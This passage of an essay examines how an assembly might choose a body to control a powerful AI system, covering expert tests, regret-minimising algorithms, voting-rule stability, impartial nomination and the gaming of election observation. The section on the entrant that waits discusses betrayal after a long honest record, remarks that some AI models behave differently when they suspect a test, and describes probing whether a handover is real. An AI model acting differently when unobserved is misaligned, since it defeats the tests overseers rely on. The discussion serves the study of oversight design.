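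If no entrant is right, a comparison may still produce a clear winner. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives the example of a fair coin that decides whether it rains, with one forecaster who always says 60% and another who always says 10%. Both are wrong, but if it rains on five days out of ten, the likelihood ratio is about 135 to 1 in favour of the first. The ratio correctly identifies the better forecaster, but the assembly could easily mistake it for evidence that the winner is good.

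*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) describes a contract that deters ignorant experts by comparing two experts' scores. Each expert receives a small fixed fee plus the amount by which their score beats the other's, and pays if they fall far enough behind. Suppose the fee is 0.1 and an ignorant expert thinks the true chance of an event could be 20% or 80%. An informed expert expects to earn at least 0.1. The ignorant expert can limit their losses by forecasting 50%, but against an informed rival they still lose 0.08 on average after the fee, under the paper's scoring rule. The contract works even with a single event, but only if ignorant experts fear that their rival is informed and judge by the worst case, because two ignorant experts who give the same forecast both collect the fee.

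### Following whoever has done best

An assembly with plenty of time could stop trying to identify experts and gradually shift its trust towards the bodies whose advice works out. The multiplicative weights algorithm does this with a guarantee. Each of *N* entrants starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the selector follows one entrant, chosen at random with chances in proportion to the weights. It then finds out how badly each entrant's advice would have turned out, expressed as a loss between 0 and 1, and updates the weights:

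new weight = old weight × *e*^(−*η* × loss)

The number *η* controls how quickly the selector reacts. The selector's *regret* is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the single best entrant, which nobody could have identified at the start. If there are *T* rounds and *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), then

regret ≤ √((*T*/2) ln *N*)

For ten entrants and 1,000 rounds, *η* is about 0.136, so a loss of 1 reduces an entrant's weight by about 13%. The regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. With 10,000 entrants, a thousand times as many, the bound only doubles, to 68.

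The proof follows the total of all the weights, which starts at *N*. At the end, it must be at least as large as the best entrant's weight, *e*^(−*η* × best entrant's total loss). But in each round the total shrinks whenever the selector expects a loss, by a factor of at most *e*^(−*η* × expected loss + *η*²/8). Putting the two together gives

regret ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8

A small *η* makes the selector learn slowly, and a large one makes it overreact to bad luck. The chosen value makes the two terms equal, at about 17 each in the example.

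This guarantee makes no assumptions about how the losses arise. The bound holds even if an opponent knows the algorithm and arranges every loss to defeat it, as long as the opponent has to act before each random draw. The algorithm also can't do much harm by trusting an ignorant entrant that happens to give good advice, unlike the tests of expertise. But regret compares the selector only with the best entrant available, so if all ten bodies give terrible advice, following the least terrible one still counts as success.

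### Contests with a single winner

The algorithm divides trust among the entrants, but most contests give the whole prize to the top scorer, and this encourages entrants to misreport what they believe. Suppose ten bodies all think an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the best Brier score on this event wins. If they all say 70%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning. A body that says 100% instead will beat the other nine whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 70%. The Brier score encourages honesty when every forecaster is rewarded according to their score, but this contest rewards only the winner.

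Exaggerating on any one question helps less when there are more questions, but entrants still have a reason to do it. A contest with one winner also rewards anyone who can enter under many names. An organisation could set up 1,024 front groups and have each predict, with complete certainty, a different sequence of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so that one group would get all ten right.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues designed a competition that removes the incentive to exaggerate. For each event, a lottery awards one point. With *N* forecasters, and scores between 0 and 1 from a rule that rewards honesty, each forecaster's chance of getting the point is

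1/*N* + (own score − average score of the others)/*N*

The forecaster with the most points at the end wins. In the example, a body that honestly says 70% has a 10% chance of getting the point. If it says 100%, its expected score falls from 0.79 to 0.70, and its chance of getting the point falls to 9.1%. Honesty is best because the chance of a point depends on the size of the score, not on who scores highest.

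Over many events, forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if the outcome of one event doesn't change what they believe about the others. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches certainty. This may take many events, because even a perfect forecaster among ten can have at most a 20% chance of winning each point. Rafael Frongillo and colleagues later showed that standard learning algorithms in the same family as multiplicative weights need far fewer events when there are many forecasters, and still keep the forecasters approximately honest. Neither method by itself protects against front groups, so the assembly would still have to check who was behind each entry.

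### When only the winner's results are visible

The multiplicative weights algorithm requires data on how every entrant's advice would have turned out. This is easy to get for forecasts, since one outcome can be used to score all of them, but much harder for decisions. A government that raises a tax never finds out what would have happened if it had cut the tax. When the selector sees only the loss of the entrant it followed, a modified algorithm has a bound of √(2*TN* ln *N*). For ten entrants and 1,000 rounds, this is about 215, more than six times the bound when the selector sees every entrant's loss.

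Regret compares losses in the rounds as they happened. This is a further problem if one body's decisions change the situation the next one faces, because regret then can't show how things would have gone if another body had been in charge from the start.

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees the results of the government's choices but not of the opposition's, unless the two agree. One side knows everything the other knows plus something useful, and each side cares only about appearing better informed. Babichenko asks whether the public can identify the better-informed side by scoring each round and averaging the scores.

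A track record can expose an entrant that knows nothing if both sides have to commit themselves at the same time, but no scoring rule can do this in general if one side reacts to the other. Oppositions usually do react, and so would the nine bodies that lost the founding assembly's contest. The assembly could ask them to submit their recommendations in sealed envelopes before the winner announced each decision.

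Even then, the test would affect the decisions. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half of the benefit that the best decisions would bring, and tossing a coin already secures half. A government trying to pass the test doesn't necessarily choose what it thinks best for the public. But if both sides did choose what they thought best, the public couldn't work out from the results whether the opposition would have done better. To learn who should decide next time, the public therefore has to accept much worse decisions in the meantime.

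### Late outcomes and questions of value

A track record takes time to build. With ten entrants, the multiplicative weights algorithm needs about 460 rounds to reduce its regret bound to 0.05 per round, which would take nearly nine years if one question were settled each week. The effects of giving a body authority over an AI system's values might not be clear for decades, and a long reflection could last for centuries. The assembly could use questions that can be settled sooner, but a body that predicts next year's harvest well may have no special insight into the next century.

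No future event will settle some questions, such as whether an AI system should put freedom above equality. The assembly could ask the bodies to predict what a large group of citizens would conclude after a year of study, and then run the study. That would produce an outcome to score the predictions against, but whoever ran the study could influence which body won.

A good forecasting record is evidence that a body is knowledgeable, but not that it has good intentions. A body that could perfectly predict the consequences of every policy might use this ability to find the policy that would keep it in power. If the assembly selected on forecasting alone, it could choose the most capable of its power-seeking entrants.

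### The entrant that waits

An entrant that plans to betray the public would have every reason to behave well until it had control. If it decides honestly for 999 rounds and betrays the public in round 1,000, then for the first 999 rounds it does the same things with the same probabilities as a body that is always honest. The ratio that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's method would calculate from their behaviour stays at 1 over those rounds, and no other test of that record can tell the two apart. A longer record doesn't help if the entrant knows which round is the last.

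The multiplicative weights algorithm would give the traitor nearly all the weight if the traitor worked a little harder than everyone else. Suppose the traitor averages a loss of 0.30 per round over the first 999 rounds, while the nine honest bodies average 0.35. By round 1,000, the selector follows the traitor with about 99% probability. The betrayal then adds at most 1 to the selector's total loss, so the regret bound still holds. But the bound counts every round equally. If the last round matters as much as the other 999 put together, the guarantee does little to limit the loss that the assembly cares about.

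A long trial is of some use against this strategy. It removes entrants who are impatient or incompetent, and the public benefits from 999 rounds of good decisions. It also makes waiting difficult, because a power-seeking body has to keep its members loyal and quiet for years. But a large enough final prize can make all of this worthwhile for the body.

The assembly could try to hide which handover of control over the AI system is real. If a body faced 1,000 identical-looking handovers and only one was real, a betrayal at a random moment would almost certainly happen in a rehearsal, where the assembly could see it and disqualify the body. This works only while the body can't recognise the real handover, and some AI models already behave differently when they suspect a test. A body could also check whether a handover was real by giving the AI system a small, harmless instruction that would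 have a visible effect in the outside world, then waiting to see whether anything happened.

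## Can a group use its own rule to choose its rule?

The founding assembly's delegates will disagree about which of the ten bodies should get the job. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, so the delegates will also disagree about which rule to use. If they vote on that, they will need another rule for that vote. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock called this "a problem of infinite regression" in *The Calculus of Consent*, their 1962 book on how groups choose constitutions. They escaped it by turning to unanimity, since a rule that everyone accepts needs no further rule to justify it. But unanimity gives every delegate a veto, and a delegate who secretly works for one of the ten bodies could hold out for whichever rule favours it.

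In *Social Mechanism Design*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) think the fear of a regress is unfounded. They argue that people's views about rules are fairly simple and coherent, so hardly anyone wants one kind of rule for the decision, another for choosing that rule and a third for choosing the second. People also accept results they dislike when they accept the rule that produced them. If three friends vote two to one for a restaurant, an outvoted friend who believes in majority rule will accept the result.

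This is convincing for friends choosing a restaurant. It is less convincing for delegates who care mainly about who wins, because they will judge each rule by the body it would choose, and so their argument about rules will be the same as their argument about bodies.

### Voting on the voting rule

The economist Semih Koray asked which voting rules would survive if all the delegates knew one another's rankings of the options and each preferred whichever rule would produce the better result by their own ranking. A rule is *self-selective* if a group that used it to choose among voting rules would keep it. Where two rules would produce the same result, the definition lets voters break the tie in whatever way helps the rule survive. A rule is *universally* self-selective if it is self-selective whatever the voters' rankings are and whichever rival rules are on the list.

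Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that when there can be three or more options, dictatorship is the only unanimous and neutral rule that passes this test. A unanimous rule picks any option that everyone ranks first, and a neutral rule ignores the options' names. A dictatorship passes because the dictator always gets their first choice, so no other rule could give them anything better.

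*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) shows how two familiar rules fail. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Under the Borda rule, with four options, each first place earns 4 points, each second 3, each third 2 and each last 1, and the highest total wins. Here are two possible sets of rankings for five delegates choosing among bodies A, B, C and D.

| Delegate | First case | Second case |
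|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | B, D, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, D, A | C, B, D, A |
| 5 | B, C, D, A | D, B, C, A |

In both cases plurality chooses A and Borda chooses B. In the first, A has three first places, but B beats it on points by 17 to 14. Three of the five delegates prefer A to B, so they want plurality. If the group uses Borda to choose between the two rules, plurality wins by 8 points to 7 and the group drops Borda. In the second case, A leads with only two first places, while B has 16 points and no other option has more than 12. Three delegates prefer B to A, so they want Borda, and a group that uses plurality to choose between the rules will drop plurality.

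Koray's result still holds when a rule only has to survive head-to-head contests. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that a neutral rule that always survives these contests also survives against any longer list, so dictatorship is still the only unanimous and neutral rule that passes. Head-to-head contests are the more realistic test because countries rarely choose from a long list of voting systems. New Zealand's voters replaced theirs in a head-to-head referendum in 1993, and Britain's voters kept theirs in another in 2011.

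The paper also has a more encouraging result for groups whose rankings always produce a *strong Condorcet winner*, an option that more than half the voters prefer to each of the others. The rule that picks this option is then the only self-selective rule that is unanimous and neutral and treats all voters alike. With only two rules to choose between, both plurality and Borda amount to a majority vote, and a majority always prefers the Condorcet winner to any other option a rival rule would pick. In both cases above, the rule that picks the Condorcet winner would have survived, choosing A in the first and B in the second.

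There may be no such option, though. Suppose three delegates are ranking three bodies. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. If their rule picks A, the second and third delegates both prefer C. They can get it by voting for the rule "let the third delegate decide", which passes by two votes to one. The third delegate then has no reason to give the power back. The same happens if the rule picks B or C, except that a different delegate ends up in charge.

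Real delegates would probably hesitate to create a dictator just to win one vote. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, accept that some voters have ethical objections to dictatorship even when it would suit them. They also think the original test is too strict, because a rule has to hold up against rivals that no society would consider. They therefore exclude any rival rule that could pick an option when everyone prefers another. Apart from dictatorship, only one strange kind of rule passes this weaker test. It discards every option that everyone ranks below some other option, then picks the remaining one that a particular voter likes least.

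It also doesn't mean much if a rule selects itself on one occasion. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, 19 voters rank four options, and four rules (plurality, Borda, plurality with a runoff, and any rule that picks the Condorcet winner) choose four different winners. When the voters use each rule to choose among the four rules, each one selects itself, so an assembly could not settle on a rule by trying all four.

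### Constitutions that last

Koray's voters know exactly what each rule would give them, but the voters in *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000) have to settle on a rule before they know what they will be voting about. Each future vote is on a proposed change, and the rule is the number of votes, *s*, that a proposal needs to pass. Voters differ in how likely they are to favour change, and each wants the rule that will most often give the result they want. The rule is *self-stable* if, for every other possible number, fewer than *s* voters would prefer that number to *s*.

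If everyone is equally likely to favour change and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This holds even for a very conservative group, because however the vote splits, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side.

A mixed group may have no self-stable rule. Suppose that, of five voters, three favour change half the time, the fourth 3/8 of the time and the fifth 3/16 of the time. The first three would prefer that proposals need two votes, the fourth would prefer three and the fifth would prefer four. If the rule is three votes, the first three voters have enough votes to lower it to two. The fourth and fifth voters then have enough to raise it back to three, and the group can alternate between the two rules indefinitely. Four voters would also lower a requirement of four, and everyone would change a requirement of one or five.

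A separate rule for amendments stops this. If ordinary proposals need a majority but a change to the voting rule needs everyone's consent, the fourth and fifth voters can block the move from three votes to two. Barbera and Jackson prove that this combination is self-stable in every group. Majority rule gives the voters as a whole the result they want as often as any rule can, so no other threshold can be better for all of them. At least one voter will therefore refuse the change.

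A weaker amendment rule may not be enough. In a group of 16, suppose 11 voters favour change 99% of the time and the other five only 1%. The 11 make up more than two-thirds of the group, so a two-thirds amendment rule lets them reduce the votes a proposal needs from nine to six. The problem is worse if the amendment rule is easier to satisfy than the ordinary one. California used to require a two-thirds vote for school bonds, but its voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000, 53.4% of them voted to lower it to 55%.

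Barbera and Jackson assume that all votes count equally. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, also lets voters consider unequal arrangements, and the results are much bleaker. Among rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and a unanimous vote always decides, dictatorship is the only one sure to last if each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. This result depends on voters sometimes approving a change that makes no difference to them. If they keep the existing rule in such cases, a few other rules, including a majority vote among just three of the voters, also last whatever the voters expect to be voting on. A group that wants to keep equal votes would therefore do well to prevent ordinary amendments from introducing unequal ones.

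Gafni also doubts that a strict amendment rule protects much, because ordinary votes decide budgets, appointments and emergencies, and whoever controls those can make the amendment rule ineffective. This is a serious problem for the founding assembly. Even if it required every delegate's consent to change the winner's mandate, a winner that controlled a powerful AI system through its everyday decisions might never need to change it.

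None of these results show that a stable rule is a good one. Barbera and Jackson explicitly study which constitutions will survive, not which are better. Dictatorship passes every stability test described here, and so would a power-seeking body that was given the job and then asked whether it should keep it. A bad rule could also be very stable if the founding assembly chose it and required unanimity to change it.

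### Voting dishonestly

The delegates may also misreport what they want. Suppose five of them vote by plurality, with ties going to A. A and B get two votes each, and C gets one. If the delegate who voted for C prefers B to A, that delegate would do better to vote for B.

Choosing a better rule can't remove this temptation altogether. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that any voting rule that doesn't use chance and has at least three possible winners is either a dictatorship or one under which some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Koray connected this result to his own theorem by showing that, among unanimous and neutral rules, the universally self-selective ones are exactly those that never reward misreporting and never change their winner when a losing option drops out.

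With ten bodies to choose from, the assembly therefore can't find an ordinary voting rule under which delegates can never gain by lying, unless the rule makes one delegate a dictator. The theorem doesn't show how often lying would help. A delegate also has to guess how the others will vote, which is harder in a large assembly than in a group of five. With only two options, nobody can gain by voting against their real preference under majority rule. But somebody would first have to cut the ten bodies down to two, and that person would have most of the power.

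The theorem assumes that voters might rank the options in any order. Its conclusion can fail if something is known about their preferences, as is often the case with people competing for a job.

### When the entrants are the voters

The ten bodies probably understand deliberation better than the delegates do, so the assembly might ask them to nominate one another. Each could name as many of the others as it liked, and the body with the most nominations would win. But a body that wants the job would hurt its own chances by nominating a close rival.

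*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies this problem on the assumption that each candidate cares only about whether it is selected. Under this assumption, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. A selection rule is *impartial* if the nominations a candidate makes can never affect its own chance of winning. Candidates then have nothing to gain by lying, and the question is how well such a rule can pick someone with many nominations.

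An impartial rule that doesn't use chance can choose very badly. Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B, who nominate each other, and the rule must pick one. Say it picks A. If B withdraws its nomination, the rule can't switch to B, because B would then have gained by withdrawing. It must still pick A, which now has no nominations, although B has one. Alon and colleagues prove that the problem remains for any number of candidates and any fixed number of places, even if all but one of the candidates get a place. Every such rule will sometimes select only candidates with no nominations when somebody else has one.

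Requiring everyone to nominate exactly one other candidate doesn't solve this. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) reports that Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin showed that no impartial rule without chance can meet two modest demands at once: never to pick a candidate with no nominations, and always to pick one whom all the others nominated.

Random partition does much better. For a single winner, it works like this:

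1. Toss a coin for each body to put it in group 1 or group 2.
2. Toss another coin to decide which group the winner will come from.
3. Count only the nominations that the other group gave to members of that group.
4. Appoint the body with the most.

The rule is impartial because it uses nominations only from bodies that can no longer win. On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular body. The most popular body has a one in two chance of being in the winning group, and if it is, each of its supporters has a one in two chance of being in the other group, where their nominations count. If the most popular body has eight nominations, the winner has at least two on average.

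That guarantee is weak, but it describes the worst case, and the usual result may be much better. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) raises it to a half by going through the candidates one at a time in a random order. The rule keeps a provisional winner and replaces it whenever the next candidate has more nominations from those already considered, not counting the nomination made by the provisional winner. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) shows that the same procedure gets close to three-quarters when the most popular candidate has a great many nominations, but with ten bodies no candidate can have more than nine.

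No impartial rule for choosing a single winner can guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than half the highest number any candidate receives. If two candidates nominate each other, at least one of them has no more than a one in two chance of winning. If that candidate withdraws its nomination of the other, its own chance can't change, because the rule is impartial, even though it is now the only candidate with a nomination.

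Advice from outside can improve on this. Cembrano and colleagues consider an expert, or an AI system that isn't a candidate, who predicts which candidate will be the most popular. If each candidate nominates exactly one other, putting the predicted winner last in the random order guarantees the best result when the prediction is right and half of that when it is wrong. Without advice, the random order guarantees two-thirds in this setting, so the assembly wouldn't lose much by listening to a bad adviser. But if candidates can make as many nominations as they like, a rule that relies completely on the adviser guarantees nothing when the adviser is wrong.

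All these guarantees are about nominations, and honest nominations are evidence of quality only if the bodies can recognise quality and care about it. Impartiality removes one reason to lie, but a power-seeking body may have others. For example, if it thinks it can't win, it may nominate an ally or the rival it could most easily control.

A body could also make a deal with another. Alon and colleagues show that if a rule must also prevent every member of a group of candidates from gaining by lying together, it can hardly do better than picking at random, even when the groups have only two members. Suppose nobody has nominated anyone. At least two of the ten bodies then have at most a one in nine chance of winning. If those two nominate each other, the rule mustn't raise both their chances, so one of them still has at most a one in nine chance. That body can then withdraw its own nomination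 without changing its chance. It is now the only body with any support, yet its chance of winning is still at most one in nine, compared with one in ten if the winner were drawn by lot.

The US National Science Foundation has tried having grant applicants assess one another. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), an analysis of that scheme argued that two colluding applicants could do significant harm. In the founding assembly's contest, one organisation could secretly run two of the ten bodies.

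## How have governments gamed the signs of a fair election?

Proofs can show that gaming is possible, but election observation has a long enough history to show how gaming develops when selectors and entrants spend decades adapting to each other. Foreign governments and a country's own citizens can't watch every polling station themselves, so since the 1960s they have increasingly relied on election observers to judge whether an election was fair. These are official delegations of foreigners who watch the campaign, the voting and the count and then publish a verdict. The government holding the election is the entrant. The selectors are the donors who decide whether to give it aid and the citizens who decide whether to accept the result, and the observers supply the quality signal.

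### Why governments that cheat invite observers

In October 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the Organization of American States and the United Nations to observe his country's elections. Both refused, saying they lacked the facilities. In 2006 observers attended more than 80% of the world's national elections, though they still needed each government's invitation. When Iran held an election without foreign observers in 2009, politicians and newspapers around the world treated their absence as a reason to think the election was stolen.

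Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, explains the spread of election observation as costly signalling, the mechanism Spence described for schooling. Powerful states began to favour democratic governments with aid, trade and membership of international organisations, cautiously in the 1960s and openly in the 1980s. A government that planned a fair election but had no reputation for holding them could prove its intentions by inviting observers who would catch it if it cheated. Once enough governments had done this, donors assumed that every honest government would, and they treated the lack of an invitation as evidence of guilt. Governments that planned to cheat then had to invite observers too, and try to fool them.

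Suppose that refusing observers costs a government 100 units of aid and recognition. If it invites them and they condemn the election, it loses the same 100 and another 50 through protests at home. A government that intends to cheat should invite observers if

chance of condemnation × cost of condemnation < cost of refusing

With these numbers, a cheating government should invite observers whenever the chance of condemnation is below two in three. In 1958 there was almost no penalty for refusing observers, so few cheats had a reason to risk inviting them. The custom of inviting observers gave cheats that reason by adding a penalty for refusal. Hyde points out that critics often complain that observers approve flawed elections, and that this possibility is one of the main reasons cheats invite them. If observers had caught every fraud, they would have received fewer invitations.

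The penalty for a bad election varies considerably between countries. Observers withdrew from Togo's 1993 presidential election before the vote, and the European Union did not resume full cooperation until Togo held a credible election in 2007. Egypt refused observers in 2005 but kept its American aid because the United States needed Egypt as an ally.

### What observers changed on election day

The best evidence that observers deter fraud comes from Armenia's 2003 presidential election, when President Robert Kocharian was seeking re-election. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose election office has a reputation for strictness, sent 233 observers to the first round. Its staff gave each team a list of polling stations chosen without information about how people there were likely to vote. Hyde therefore treats the choice as close to random and compares the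 stations that observers visited with the ones they didn't.

In the first round, Kocharian averaged about 54% of the vote at polling stations without observers and about 48% at stations with them. In the second round, that gap was only two points, but stations that observers had visited in the first round gave him about four points less than stations they hadn't. Officials there may have expected the observers to come back.

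Observers reached about 42% of the polling stations in the first round, so a six-point gap would have lowered Kocharian's national vote share by roughly 2.5 points. His official total was 49.48%, just short of the 50% he needed to avoid a runoff. Hyde concludes that the observers may have caused the runoff, which Kocharian won.

The lists weren't truly random, however. Teams covered 70% of the stations in the capital but only about a quarter in the Shirak region. If Kocharian was less popular in the capital, some of the gap would reflect politics and not fraud. Hyde finds that adjusting for whether a station was urban, or close to Kocharian's native Nagorno-Karabakh, hardly changes the result. This is reassuring, though a comparison within each region would be more convincing. Deterrence was also far from complete, since the observers reported significant irregularities, including stuffed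 ballot boxes, in more than a tenth of the stations they visited.

For the signal to separate honest governments from cheats, observers must also harm honest governments less than they harm cheats. Hyde tested this in Indonesia in 2004, where few people expected the government to cheat. The Carter Center, an American election-monitoring organisation, let Hyde assign its teams to villages at random. President Megawati Sukarnoputri received about 6.5% more votes in the assigned villages than in the others, even though the teams reached fewer than a quarter of the assigned villages. Megawati still lost the election and handed over power peacefully.

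Nobody had predicted that observers would help the incumbent. Hyde's best guess is that polling stations expecting observers to return stayed open until the legal closing time, which gave the incumbent's less enthusiastic supporters time to vote. One election of each kind can't establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the theory, because observers reduced the incumbent's vote only in the election where the government cheated.

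### Where the cheating went

Observers are best at spotting fraud in the casting and counting of votes, so governments learned to cheat in other ways. Hyde describes an arms race in which governments kept finding ways around the new methods observers added.

| What governments did | How observers responded |
|---|---|
| Changed the totals after the count | Recorded the results at a random sample of polling stations |
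| Stuffed ballot boxes in remote areas | Sent more people, and sent them to the countryside |
| Manipulated the voter register | Audited the register |
| Dominated the media | Measured how much coverage each candidate received |
| Campaigned with public money | Stationed observers in the country months before the vote |
| Rewrote the electoral law | Reviewed the law and recommended changes |

The observers' most successful answer was the first, known as a quick count. It helped to show that Ferdinand Marcos had lost the Philippine election of 1986. If a candidate's share typically varies by 15 points from one station to another, a random sample of 1,000 similarly sized stations will estimate the national result to within about one point, 19 times out of 20. A government that announces something very different has then produced the evidence against itself. (Risk-limiting audits, which check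 a random sample of ballots, rely on similar statistics.)

Observers have found no check as decisive for the later rows of the table. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega led a change in the law that let a candidate win the presidency with 35% of the vote instead of 45%. After three defeats, he won in 2006 with 38%, and reputable observers endorsed the election. The change was legal and the votes were real, so observers checking the ballots would have found nothing wrong.

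Observers also have much less time than the governments they watch, which can spend a whole term preparing. According to International IDEA's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, which draws on a survey of missions' final reports, organisations had an average of 80 observers present on election day and spent 24 days in the country.

Moving the cheating may also make it more harmful. Stuffing ballot boxes corrupts one election, but bullying newspapers, packing the courts or making civil servants campaign for the government weakens institutions that people also need between elections. Political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno looked for this effect in 944 elections held around the world between 1990 and 2007. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, they found that high-quality monitoring was followed by declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and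 media freedom.

After the OSCE condemned Armenia's 2003 election, Kocharian's government turned to biased media coverage and pressure on public employees. Its allies won the 2007 parliamentary election, and this time the observers judged the election acceptable.

Simpser and Donno's result is a correlation, and observers may be especially likely to go to countries where institutions are already in trouble. But the explanation is plausible because foreign powers pay most attention to election day. In Ukraine in 2004, the government cracked down on independent news media and somebody poisoned the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. The United States and the European Union didn't condemn the election until evidence of falsified votes appeared.

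Simpser and Donno would keep election observation, which at least stops governments from going back to stuffing ballot boxes. They also suggest publicly rating leaders' democratic credentials in a way that would affect their careers after office. The ratings would cover conduct between elections, but leaders could try to manipulate them too.

Election observers can also change how the opposition behaves. An opposition party has the most to lose if foreigners approve a rigged election. In work quoted by the political science website Good Authority, Hyde and Emily Beaulieu find that observers make a boycott more likely. A boycott keeps the government from staging a convincing contest, but it also leaves voters with less choice and observers with less to assess.

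### Choosing and imitating the judges

A government that can't hide its cheating can look for more lenient observers. Before Zimbabwe's parliamentary election of 2000, Robert Mugabe's government invited observers from everywhere and then kept changing the conditions. It banned all non-governmental organisations from observing and refused to accredit anyone from the United Kingdom. Before the presidential election of 2002, it excluded observers from six European countries, and the European Union abandoned its plan to send a mission and imposed sanctions. The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British colonies, condemned the election and suspended Zimbabwe for a year. But the Organisation of African Unity called it free and fair, which gave Mugabe a favourable verdict to quote.

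Other governments have helped to create new groups of election observers. Russia objected to the OSCE's criticism of elections in former Soviet countries, and the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a regional organisation in which Russia is the leading power, began sending its own observers. A supposedly independent group with almost the same name then appeared in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod. Hyde reports that its findings were virtually identical to those of the CIS, perhaps so that a government could claim approval from both an official body and a private one. After Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election, the OSCE concluded in a 42-page report that the laws and political environment had prevented genuine competition. The CIS, in a ten-page report, found the election competitive and open.

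*Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026) uses the common name "zombie" monitors for organisations that imitate serious election observers without their independence or methods. At least 141 organisations observed national elections outside long-established rich democracies between 2000 and 2020. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of these elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, when they covered about as many as high-quality monitors did.

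These figures count an organisation as low-quality if it hasn't signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, a set of standards launched at the United Nations in 2005. By that test, 107 of the 141 fail. Under an alternative test, an organisation fails if more than half of its final reports are unpublished or shorter than three pages. By that test, 113 fail, including 14 that have signed the declaration. Both tests are reasonable for research, but if donors used them to decide whom to believe, a zombie could pass by signing the declaration and publishing longer reports.

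The wish to reassure voters after a rigged election only partly explains why governments invite low-quality monitors, since democracies such as South Africa have also hosted them and some dictatorships have not. Once other differences between countries are taken into account, a country's own level of democracy does not reliably predict whether it will host them.

Ties to Russia better predict whether a country will host low-quality monitors. A country that exports nothing to Russia has a predicted 42% chance of hosting one, compared with 60% for a country that sends a quarter of its exports there. Russia had reason to promote these monitors after criticism from observers helped set off protests that toppled governments in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. A government that depends on Russia may accept Russian-backed observers as a favour, and one that belongs to a regional organisation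 of autocracies may be expected to welcome that organisation's observers. The percentages are correlations, and trade with Russia partly reflects geography and history, but they still mean that donors shouldn't treat the presence of a low-quality monitor as proof that the host plans to cheat.

A government can use the reputations of established election officials instead of creating a new organisation. The European Platform for Democratic Elections (EPDE) keeps a database of people who take part in fake election observation. In 2026, EPDE's *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers* identified 29 current or former election officials who had lent their names to politically biased missions between March 2024 and October 2025. The elections included Russia's in 2024 and the Belarusian presidential election of January 2025, which Alexander Lukashenko won with over 87% of the vote. The heads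 of the electoral commissions of South Africa, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe were among those who praised the Belarusian election. At the time, leading members of Belarus's independent observation group were in prison.

An election commissioner is useful to such a government because the title suggests that a foreign institution has approved the result. EPDE notes that a listing doesn't show that the official's institution authorised the visit or agreed with the statement. EPDE also judges for itself whether a visitor was independent, used a proper method and disclosed who was paying, although people can contest their entries. It sees signs that the practice is becoming more organised. In April 2026 a conference in Moscow drew more than 150 participants from 60 countries, according to its organisers, and led to the creation of an international association of "independent" electoral experts.

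### Answering a critical report

A friendly verdict may prevent protests or sanctions just by creating doubt, even if it convinces no one that the election was fair. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) finds that conflicting verdicts make people less certain whether misconduct took place and whether observers are reliable. A zombie observer can therefore damage the reputation of serious observers even if its own is poor.

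In early 2026, Özkaraca and Pratt tested how well governments can answer criticism by asking about 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. Some read only that the opposition had challenged the result. Others also read that observers from the European Union or the African Union had found the election unfair. Some of this second group then read a government reply that either attacked the observers as biased and ignorant or cited a favourable verdict from the East African Community, a regional body that served as the zombie monitor in the study.

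People who saw no observers' report rated the election's integrity at 5.1 out of 10. The critical report lowered this rating by nearly two points, whichever organisation it came from, and it persuaded supporters of both main political coalitions. Neither reply from the government raised the average rating. The attack may have backfired slightly, since people who read it were somewhat more willing to protest.

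The second experiment put 205 current and former American officials into a simulated meeting of the National Security Council about the same election. The critical report lowered their confidence in the election by 25 points out of 100. The attack on the observers restored about eight of those points, and citing the zombie observer group restored a similar number. Officials who read the attack were also less willing to continue aid to Kenya, but citing the zombie group did not have this effect. If this is right, a government benefits more from citing a zombie group than from attacking its critics.

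The results for the officials are much less certain than those for the Kenyans. Only about 2% of the people Özkaraca and Pratt contacted took part, and neither reply's effect on confidence in the election was statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.06 and 0.09). The officials may have been easier to sway, but we would need a larger experiment to confirm it.

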